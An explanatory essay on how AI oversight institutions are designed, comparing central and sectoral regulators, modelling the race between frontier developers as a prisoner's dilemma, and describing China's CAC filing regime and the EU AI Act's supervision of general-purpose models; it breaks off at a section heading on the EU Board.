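# Central AI Oversight and Coordination Among AI Developers: How Institutions Are Designed

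## What a central AI authority does and why developers may need coordinating

In AI oversight, public bodies write rules for developing and using artificial intelligence, check whether companies follow them, and act when companies break them. Some governments give most of this work to a central AI authority, a single public body with main responsibility for a country or bloc. Others choose distributed oversight, in which existing regulators of medicines, banks or personal data each handle AI in their own sector. The choice became harder once companies began selling general-purpose AI models. These models can do many tasks, and other firms build them into many products, so they don't belong to any one sector. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the most capable level available, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They compete hard, which is one reason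 some people want governments involved.

In *Regulatory Design Choices for AI*, Huq (2026) divides AI regulation into what the law targets, who regulates, and what form the rules take. Scholars have written a good deal about the form of the rules but, in Huq's view, less about who should regulate.

### The separate jobs of a regulator

A government that wants "an AI regulator" has at least seven jobs to hand out, and it need not give them all to the same body:

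- Set rules. A legislature passes a law and an agency fills in the detail. US agency rules bind companies, as AI Now Institute's *I. Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* notes, and agencies use them to require tests, audits and incident reports. Guidance can cover the same ground but binds nobody.
- Test models. Staff give a model tasks to find out what it can do, for example whether it can break into a computer network.
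- Approve releases. Officials decide whether a product may go on sale before it does.
- Collect incident reports. A company notifies the authority, within a set time, that something has gone wrong. Makers of medical devices in the US must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).
- Investigate. Officials demand documents, question staff and inspect premises.
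- Punish. The authority fines a company, orders a product off the market or goes to court.
- Coordinate other agencies. Someone decides which regulator handles a case and keeps definitions consistent between them.

The FDA does most of these jobs for vaccines, but few bodies do as many. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices in the US, has long experience of investigating companies. Yet Guha, Lawrence and colleagues judged in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that it lacked the technical and institutional capacity to run a full-scale programme of AI audits. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models but cannot order a developer to do anything, so the campaign group ControlAI has proposed turning it into a regulator with power to enforce safety standards.

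An authority may also fail to use its legal powers. US law requires sponsors of clinical trials to record their results in a federal database, and those who report late can face penalties of thousands of dollars. Guha and colleagues cite a study in which almost 55% of the sampled trials broke the reporting rules, yet officials had avoided punishing anyone.

### Licences, registers, self-regulators and institutes

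Licensing makes an activity unlawful until an authority approves it. A vaccine maker, for instance, must send the FDA its trial data and wait for a long review before selling the vaccine. Registration requires people to file information with an authority, as car owners do with a department of motor vehicles. A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision, as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does for American stockbrokers. An AI safety or security institute tests models and does research, usually without power to make or enforce rules. Its closest counterpart outside AI is a measurement laboratory such as the US standards agency NIST, which spent decades researching fingerprint matching and publishing standards before American airports began taking all ten prints from visitors.

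Licensing and registration overlap. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, lists pesticides among the products that Americans must register. Guha and colleagues treat pesticide registration as closer to licensing, because the Environmental Protection Agency weighs a pesticide's costs and benefits before accepting it.

Hadfield's own proposal, first made with two co-authors in 2023, shows how much power a register can give a government. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how much computing power and data went into a frontier model, what tests they ran, and what they know of its capabilities and risks. They would not need a licence or have to pass any test. But business customers would face penalties for buying an unregistered model, so suspending a registration would quickly halt a model's deployment, which Hadfield calls an "off-switch".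 In an emergency, this might affect a developer much as suspending a licence would. In any scheme, it therefore matters whether the authority can refuse a filing or suspend it later.

### One authority or many

In June 2023, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, compared three places to put a new US AI authority in its *AI Governance Authority Options Memo*. A standalone agency would keep expertise and institutional memory in one place, and AI would not be neglected in favor of an existing agency's other duties. However, it would cost the most and take longer to set up, and it might draw work away from the sector regulators best placed to write practical rules. An office inside an existing body, such as the Department of Commerce or the FTC, could start sooner and use its host's legal powers, but it would be bound by the host's priorities, and other agencies might not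 see it as neutral. A White House unit would be more neutral and could coordinate, but it could not regulate.

The think tank also worried that if a central body reviews an AI tool first, the sector regulator may approve it without proper scrutiny. It saw drawbacks in both ways of staffing such a body. Permanent officials are expensive and can lose touch with the industry, while fellows on loan from companies bring current knowledge but may later take a competitor's secrets back to their employers. The memo is a list of considerations rather than a study of how such bodies perform, and it concerns AI tools for particular high-consequence uses more than the release of a frontier model.

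The strongest argument for a single authority is the scarcity of expertise. Very few people can test a frontier model competently, and Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy observe in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that this expertise is increasingly concentrated in the private sector. Fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs work in government, according to a figure cited by Guha and colleagues. If such a small group were divided among a dozen regulators, each would get one or two people. A single body can also oversee the whole technology. Bassini (2023), in *Which Governance for AI?*, warns that under distributed oversight some activities might not clearly belong to any authority. Such gaps also weaken accountability, because when a harm falls between privacy, consumer and competition law, each of the three regulators can plausibly say that another was responsible.

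The same shortage weakens that argument because it also makes a new body hard to staff. Guha and colleagues advise against an AI "super-regulator" partly because, if it did manage to hire, it might draw staff from the agencies that already deal with AI. They count at least eight of these in the US government. Congress would also have to divide powers among them all without duplication, and the new body would lack deep knowledge of employment, finance or medical devices. Bassini notes that an AI authority enforcing data protection law against AI systems may interpret that law differently from the existing privacy regulator, but that without this role its purpose may be unclear. Bassini still favours an AI authority, provided that existing authorities keep their powers. The Irish research institute ADAPT Centre (2025) described a similar trade-off when Ireland was choosing its own arrangement.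 A central authority pools expertise, while spreading the work across existing regulators gives better access to sector knowledge but makes coordination harder.

Concentrating oversight in one authority gives lobbyists a single target, and regulatory capture, the drift of a regulator towards serving the firms it oversees, then affects all oversight at once. Licensing is especially vulnerable because large companies can afford requirements that keep smaller ones out. A single regulator is also more exposed to political pressure, since a government that wants gentler AI oversight has fewer appointments to make. European governments created independent regulators largely to limit such influence, as Bassini notes. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues more generally that central functions steady a system against shocks, but too much centralisation creates brittle single points of failure. *Should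 Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) found much the same tension in the history of international bodies, where centralisation offers efficiency and political weight but the resulting institution can be slow and brittle.

Slow oversight matters more in AI than in most fields. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June 2026 that even the early policy responses were at least a year behind the technology. A new agency also needs a law, a budget and a staff before it can act.

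One of the few numerical estimates in this debate comes from a British government analysis, summarised in a Canterbury Christ Church University blog. It estimated that creating a central AI regulator would cost £3 billion more in lost AI revenue between 2023 and 2032 than adapting the existing regulators' rules. The figure measures lost revenue, so it cannot be used to judge which arrangement would prevent more harm.

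Much of the disagreement is about where the danger arises. Sector regulators have the relevant knowledge when it arises in use, such as when an employer screens applicants or a hospital reads scans, but none is well placed to find a danger in the model itself. Hadfield compares general-purpose models to electricity, which governments regulate directly as well as through the appliances that run on it. This seems right for a capability like hacking, but a single authority would still find general-purpose models hard to test. Guha and colleagues point out that approval tests work best when they imitate real use, as car crash tests do, and nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance. A country can also combine sectoral and central oversight. The preferred option in the UK government's *UK AI Regulation Impact Assessment* kept the existing regulators and added central functions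 to support them.

### The race between developers

Even a careful developer may cut corners if it expects a rival to do so. A simple game shows why. Developers A and B have each finished a model, and each must choose whether to test it thoroughly or release it at once, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each developer.

| | B tests | B releases |
|---|---|---|
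| A tests | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A releases | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Suppose B tests. A gets 3 by testing and 4 by releasing, so A prefers to release. Suppose instead that B releases. A gets 0 by testing and 1 by releasing, and again prefers to release. Releasing is therefore A's dominant choice, meaning the better one whatever B does. The same holds for B. Both release and get 1 each, although both would have been better off with 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to test does not solve it, because breaking the promise still pays 4 against 3. (Agreements between competitors may also run into antitrust law.)

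If an authority imposes a penalty of 2 on any untested release, a lone releaser gets 2 instead of 4, and two releasers get −1 each. If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 2 by releasing, so A tests. If B releases, A gets 0 by testing and −1 by releasing, so A still tests. The same is true for B, so testing is the dominant strategy, and both developers get 3 without incurring the penalty. Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect, because without a penalty, releasing early yields exactly 1 more than testing, whatever the other developer does.

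The penalty has to be likely as well as large. If the authority catches only half of untested releases, a penalty of 2 amounts to 1 on average and no longer makes testing the better choice. If it catches a quarter, the penalty must exceed 4.

Foreign rivals make the problem harder. If the penalty applies to A but not to B, which works from another country, then A tests, B releases, and A gets 0. That is less than the 1 it would have had with no rule, and an untested model still reaches the market. American officials have this case in mind. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Treasury view that "We can't pause", because "the Chinese won't pause".

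The game also assumes that tests find the danger. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no settled science of frontier assessment, and that a certificate issued at one moment is inadequate for a system that keeps changing. If the tests miss something, both developers can obey the rule, receive their payoffs of 3 and still release a dangerous model. The table also omits payoffs for the public, which would bear much of the harm.

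Also, not every market is winner-takes-all, although *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) finds that existing models of AI races mostly assume this. If a developer that tested could still earn 2 from other customers while its rival released without testing, testing would be its best response to that rival, and releasing would no longer be a dominant strategy.

Repetition also changes the answer. Suppose the two developers meet repeatedly, with no penalty for cheating, and each tests until the other cheats, then releases without testing from then on. A developer that cheats gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round. Both will keep testing if each values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. If cheating can stay hidden for two rounds, that threshold rises to about 0.58. Developers can therefore show restraint without a regulator, but this depends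 on each seeing what the other does.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, build a much richer version. Two firms choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research and preparation advance at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's own capability raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's lowers them at rate β. Two equally capable firms see profits grow at α − β if they race, and at g(α − β), with no risk of disaster, if they keep pace with safety. Keeping pace is worth more to both once the effective risk of disaster from racing reaches the difference between these growth rates, (1 − g)(α − β). If racing brought 10% growth a year and safety advanced at half the top speed, this threshold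 would be a 5% risk a year.

Firms may still race after passing that point. They race when the risk is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. In between, either can be an equilibrium, meaning neither firm gains by changing course alone, and faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. An authority might not need heavy penalties in that middle range, since credible evidence that the rival is also holding back could plausibly be enough. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities until deployment, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before anyone responds.

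*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 participants, playing in pairs, chose repeatedly between safe development, worth one step forward, and unsafe development, worth one and a half steps and more money. Unsafe choices added to a player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Unsafe play did not differ significantly between the 60% and 90% maximums, although the researchers had expected less of it at 90%. Players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices, but they were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. Those who had fallen behind also leaned that way, though that effect was statistically weaker. These patterns come from exploratory analysis, and company boards may not behave like participants in a game. Still, they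 suggest that a rule which changes what developers expect of each other may achieve more than one which only increases the penalty for a mistake.

Developers' published policies are conditional in the same way. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic once promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place, but it replaced that policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's main justification was a collective action problem, because the danger depends on what all frontier developers do. Semafor's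 *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Companies have an interest in presenting their choices as forced on them, so such statements are weak evidence about motive, but they are better evidence that companies change their voluntary policies in response to what rivals do.

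### An imaginary release

Suppose a developer has trained a general-purpose model and wants to put it on sale in a month. Its tests show that the model can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them with little human help. The same skill would help defenders repair their systems, and a rival is probably only weeks behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a similar case. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, then unreleased, had learned to find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. A licensing authority could hold back the hypothetical developer's model until the authority's staff were satisfied. A registry would be told that the model exists, and might be able to suspend it. A testing institute could examine the model if the developer agreed, but could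 then only advise. If existing regulators shared the work, the developer might find that none of them was clearly responsible for a model that can hack.

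## China: registration before release under the internet regulator

A company that wants to offer a new chatbot to the Chinese public must first file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The CAC is also the office of a Communist Party commission, and it policed online content for years before chatbots became common. Both facts explain much of what chatbots are tested for under its AI rules.

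### How CAC became the lead body

CAC's first AI rules covered recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which news and videos people see. The main worry, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, was that these algorithms could manipulate public opinion. Rules on deepfakes and other synthetic media came next, followed by rules on generative AI in 2023. Information control was a central goal of all three, according to Carnegie Endowment (2023), though they also covered issues such as price discrimination and the treatment of gig workers. Each set of rules required developers to file details of their algorithms in a new government registry and pass a security self-assessment. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes the registry as central to Chinese AI governance. It also argues that Party leaders did not dictate the whole system from above, contrary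 to common belief.

CAC shares oversight with other agencies. The main legal text is the Interim Measures of 2023, available in English as AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). CAC issued them with the state planning agency and the authorities for education, science, industry, policing and broadcasting, and each supervises AI within its own field. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds the foreign ministry, the state security ministry and the army to the bodies with a stake in AI policy. China therefore spreads oversight across several bodies, with CAC as a strong lead, and has no single central AI authority.

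### From first tests to a filing number

The filing duty applies to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, as Qian writes in *China’s AI Landscape*, it covers all public-facing AI models. A provider goes through four steps:

1. It files its algorithm with CAC's central office. Lawyers at the firm Fangda Partners (Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*) describe this as the first half of a "dual filing".
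2. It assesses the security of its training data, its model and its safeguards, usually against a national standard.
3. It makes the second filing, for the generative AI service itself, through the CAC office in its province. The national CAC then completes the filing.
4. It launches the service and displays the model's name and filing number in a prominent place.

The maker of an app that only calls a model already on file can skip most of this process. The maker registers with the local office and displays the registration number.

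The national standard took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but its introduction gives support for filing and registration as one of its purposes. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation by a Georgetown University research centre, sets out 31 risks and the tests for them. The main pass marks are these:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
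|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | at most 5% refused |

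The last two tests check for opposite faults, too few refusals and too many. On samples of 300 questions each, a model must refuse at least 285 of the forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the permitted ones. The permitted questions have to cover China's political system, history and beliefs, so a developer cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions. Assessors run the test of risky questions twice, once by hand and once by software. A model could give 100 bad answers in 1,000 and still pass.

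Testing also continues after launch. The developer should update its question banks at least monthly and its library of at least 10,000 banned or sensitive keywords at least weekly. It should reassess the model after every important update.

A filing can stall at several points. Missing one required result makes that part of the assessment non-compliant, and the developer would have to fix the problem and test again. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works. The Interim Measures themselves set no deadline for completing a generative AI filing and list no grounds for refusing one, so an office with doubts appears able to leave a filing pending without formally rejecting it.

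### The number of services on file

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed national filing and local offices had registered another 955 apps and functions, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The national total was 64 at the end of 2023 and 302 at the end of 2024 (Cui, 2025). It had reached 748 by the end of 2025, with 435 local registrations, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC thus completed more filings in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

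The work falls unevenly on the provinces. Beijing alone had more than 200 models on file in January 2026, about 30% of the national total, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). Qian's study of more than 6,000 registry records found that private companies drive development and that local governments compete for AI firms with public money. Provincial officials may therefore feel some pressure to help local firms through registration, though the registry data cannot show whether this happens.

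### Registration or licensing

The government calls the procedure a filing, and the Interim Measures treat permits separately, requiring one only where another law does. Two scholars quoted in ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* disagree about how this works in practice. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who observed that many AI firms now only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices, and need no licence before launch. Matt Sheehan concludes essentially the opposite. They may partly have different firms in mind, since the procedure is much lighter for an app built on someone else's model than for a new model.

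For a new public-facing model, the procedure works much like licensing. The developer must file before launch and meet pass marks, and the service has no filing number to display until CAC completes the filing. ChinaTalk's introduction to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer on the national standard, also refers to developers getting a chatbot "approved by the regulators". For an app that calls a filed model, "registration" is a fair description.

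Many services get through, which suggests that this system, if it counts as licensing, isn't very restrictive. But CAC's announcement covers only completed filings, and outsiders can't tell how selective the system is without figures for refusals, abandoned filings and waiting times.

After a service launches, CAC and its partner agencies can still warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct a fault. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. For services offered from abroad, CAC can have other agencies block access. Local regulators have acted against unfiled services, as the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* notes. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI, CAC dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). Many products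 therefore appear to reach users without complying, though providers that break the rules also appear to face a real chance of punishment.

### Political content and severe risks

Of the standard's 31 risks, eight concern "socialist core values", including terrorism, pornography, false information and inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as infringing intellectual property, and seven concern harm to other people's health, reputation or privacy. The last two are inaccurate answers and useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The list does not mention helping users with hacking or biological weapons.

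The question bank has the same emphasis. Developers need at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks about values and discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums total 850 and 280, so three quarters of the questions with a prescribed subject are about values or discrimination. An assessor might well count instructions for a cyberattack as content that the law prohibits. But the tests measure what a model says in reply to a list of questions, not how well it could break into a computer network if someone got past its refusals.

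CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) concludes that the standards reflect the leadership's concern about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable. It also doubts that companies racing to release models will follow the standards closely, and finds that the standards body has become less transparent. Official accounts describe broader aims. The Interim Measures give equal weight to development and security and call for "tolerant and cautious" management. In a commentary on CAC's website reported by China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote that China's AI safety framework protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

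The framework Wang described is a roadmap for future standards, written by TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern in its second version about the abuse of open-source models and about humans losing control of AI. TC260 issued a third version in September 2026. That month, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, reported that the regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-assisted biology as risks. President Xi Jinping made his first known reference to losing control of AI that summer, though one contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* thought it unclear whether China's leaders worry about misaligned AI in the way safety researchers do.

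Binding tests have lagged behind official statements. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that a standards body's guidelines for AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly. A major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The think tank also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. This finding is more worrying than the ranking because it comes from inside the Chinese system and concerns a present weakness. Asia Society argues that in both China and the US, the agencies with authority over AI lack the specialised expertise to evaluate frontier models, while the people who have it often lack authority.

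### Models that developers keep to themselves

The Interim Measures do not apply to companies or research institutes that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A frontier developer can therefore train a powerful model and use it internally without filing it. Hadfield's proposed register would instead cover frontier models themselves and collect what developers know about their risks. The Chinese exemption also leaves rivals uninformed about each other's unreleased models, and Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain under that condition.

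Other rules apply whether or not a model is public, including general laws on cybersecurity and personal data. According to the University of Turku, a trial guideline that ten government departments issued in April 2026 also requires organisations working on AI to set up internal ethics committees. Government departments must organise expert reviews of high-risk work, such as systems that can influence public opinion, affect people's emotions or make their own decisions where safety is at stake. Those categories do not obviously include a model that can hack.

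### How Chinese developers coordinate

Chinese developers help write the standards by which officials judge them. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei, Baidu and MiniMax helped draft the generative AI standard, alongside universities and a research institute of the police ministry. This gives the state access to expertise it lacks and competitors a regular place to agree on methods, but it also gives large firms a chance to shape tests that smaller ones must pass. The standards committee TC260 has since created a working group on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, and a state-backed testing institution has added frontier risks to its safety benchmark.

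In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, also signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments through an industry alliance under a state-backed research academy. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found these strongly similar to the commitments that developers from several countries had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. In February 2025, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The association restated the commitments that year with slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted that DeepSeek was absent from this second round, but its absence alone does not show that it has dropped its original commitments.

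All developers competing in China's home market face the same test for political content and the same threat of suspension, so skipping the test is a poor way to get ahead. But testing for hacking or biological misuse depends mostly on voluntary commitments, and a company can still gain time on its rivals by quietly testing less than it promised.

### New rules, and a general law still to come

An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, passed in October 2025 and effective from January 2026, brought AI into a national law for the first time. The University of Turku describes the new clause as requiring ethical guidelines and stronger risk assessment, while Concordia AI found no new legal requirements in it. Both can be right if the clause assigns tasks to the state without changing companies' duties.

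More specific rules have had greater practical effect. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content twice, with a notice people can see or hear and a hidden marker for tracing it. In April 2026, CAC and four other departments issued rules for AI companions and other services that imitate human personalities. The rules took effect in July, and CAC has since begun to count such services separately in its filing announcements.

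A general AI law has been on China's agenda for more than three years. In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, planned to submit a draft to the legislature, according to Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. The State Council's 2026 plan again promised faster work on a comprehensive law, but the legislature's own plan left the timing of any debate open, according to Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). China still had no such law on 4 November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Two days later the legislature's standing committee ended a session without adopting one, though it ratified an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization.

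### The imaginary release in China

Suppose the developer of the model that can find and exploit software flaws is based in Shanghai and wants to sell access to the public in a month. It files the algorithm, runs the standard's tests and applies through CAC's Shanghai office, which might not decide within the month. If the model refuses crude requests for illegal content and handles political questions as the standard requires, it could pass with its hacking ability intact. The Interim Measures do not require the developer to volunteer what its own tests found about that ability. If officials learned of it, they could ask questions and hold up the filing, or later suspend the service.

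The developer could also keep the model for its own use, which requires no filing, or publish the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. The Interim Measures do not mention publishing weights. Something similar happened in August 2026, when the Chinese company Z.ai presented GLM-5.3, a model that had found flaws in the Linux kernel and other widely used software. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai chose to release the model in stages but acknowledged that it could not control how people modify it once the weights are public. CAC could suspend Z.ai's own service, but not the copies that other people had already downloaded.

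## The European Union: one office for the largest models

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, imposes duties on developers that sell general-purpose AI models in the EU, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can check whether they comply. Developers do not need a licence or a filing number to sell a model. The duties apply wherever a developer has its headquarters. An American and a Chinese company that both sell in Europe face the same penalty for breaching them, so neither gains an advantage there by being foreign.

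### Who supervises what

The Act treats models and systems separately. A model is the trained network, while a system is a product built with it, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. Most of the Act concerns systems. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, and sets stricter rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and exam marking, according to the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*. Lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*).

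The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities supervise most systems. They check products on the market and can order companies to correct or withdraw them. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office also supervises a system if one company made both the system and its underlying model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. For example, the Office oversees both an OpenAI chatbot and the OpenAI model it runs on. If a medical software firm builds a diagnostic tool on that model, a national authority oversees the tool, while the Office still oversees the model.

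The Act took effect in stages:

| Date | What began or will begin |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on eight practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models, without enforcement by the Commission |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to demand information, evaluate these models, order changes and impose fines |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material |
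| 2 December 2027 | Rules for most high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

Member states choose their own national authorities, and many were late. Only eight had notified the Commission of a contact point by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

### The threshold and what it triggers

The strictest duties cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would exceed that threshold in about 29 days.

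The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. These rules are in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) warned that the threshold was quickly becoming outdated as smaller models improved, and that rich developers could use disputes over classification to delay the stricter duties. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but it would have to notice a dangerous small model before designating it.

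All developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Open-source developers escape the first two duties, unless their model carries systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models have four more:

- Evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
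- Assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use.
- Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay".
- Protect the model, and the hardware it runs on, against attack.

The Act defines a serious incident by its outcome, which must be death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a model broke into a company's network but did little damage, the incident might not meet this definition, although a regulator would want to know about it.

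### What the Office can do to a developer

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes powers that escalate in three steps. The Office can demand documents. If these don't settle the matter, it can evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to fix the problem or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer commitments during talks, and the Commission can make them legally binding.

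The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while the €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Developers can also be fined for withholding information or blocking an evaluation (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

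Detailed rules for evaluations took effect on 10 August 2026. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission can ask for a model's source code and weights, and for every level of access the developer's own staff have. It can make the developer switch off logging of what the evaluators do. When it appoints an outside expert, it must consider any contract the expert had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. This protects independence, but it may rule out some of the few people who know how to test a frontier model.

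Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm and a preliminary finding that the developer broke the Act, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. This power is close to that of a licensing authority, except that a licensing authority does not need to suspect a breach.

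### The Code of Practice

The Act sets out duties in general terms, such as "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", without specifying which tests a developer should run or when to stop. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in the detail. Thirteen independent experts, chosen by the AI Office, wrote it with comments from more than a thousand participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups. They published it in July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. Developers in Europe commented on the text but did not draft it, unlike their counterparts in China.

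The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. A developer that signs it promises to:

1. Write a framework that sets out in advance how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable.
2. Study four risks for each model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
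3. Test the model and bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.
4. Release the model only if the remaining risks are acceptable under the framework.
5. Send the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, or an interim report if the full one needs up to 15 more working days.
6. Report incidents within fixed periods: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

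The five-day rule partly fills the gap in the Act's definition because it explicitly covers cyberattacks and the theft of model weights. The framework is the weak point because the developer decides how much risk is acceptable.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, and Meta refused. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter in 2025, so it has to meet its transparency and copyright duties another way.

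The legal duties apply whether or not a company signs the Code. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies, while a company that doesn't sign must prove that its own methods are adequate. Christoph reports that the Commission says in its guidelines that it will place more trust in signatories and that other companies should expect more requests for information. The Commission must also take account of commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. However, the Code gives no immunity, and only a formal European standard creates a legal presumption that a developer complies.

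The Code is a stronger way to coordinate competitors than a voluntary pledge. Unlike OpenAI's own policy, the Act makes no exception for a developer whose rivals are less careful, and signatories know that Meta, which rejected the Code, must still address systemic risk. But developers don't see each other's full reports, which go to the Office, so they have to trust that the Office would notice if a rival cheated.

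### The Board and the scientific panel

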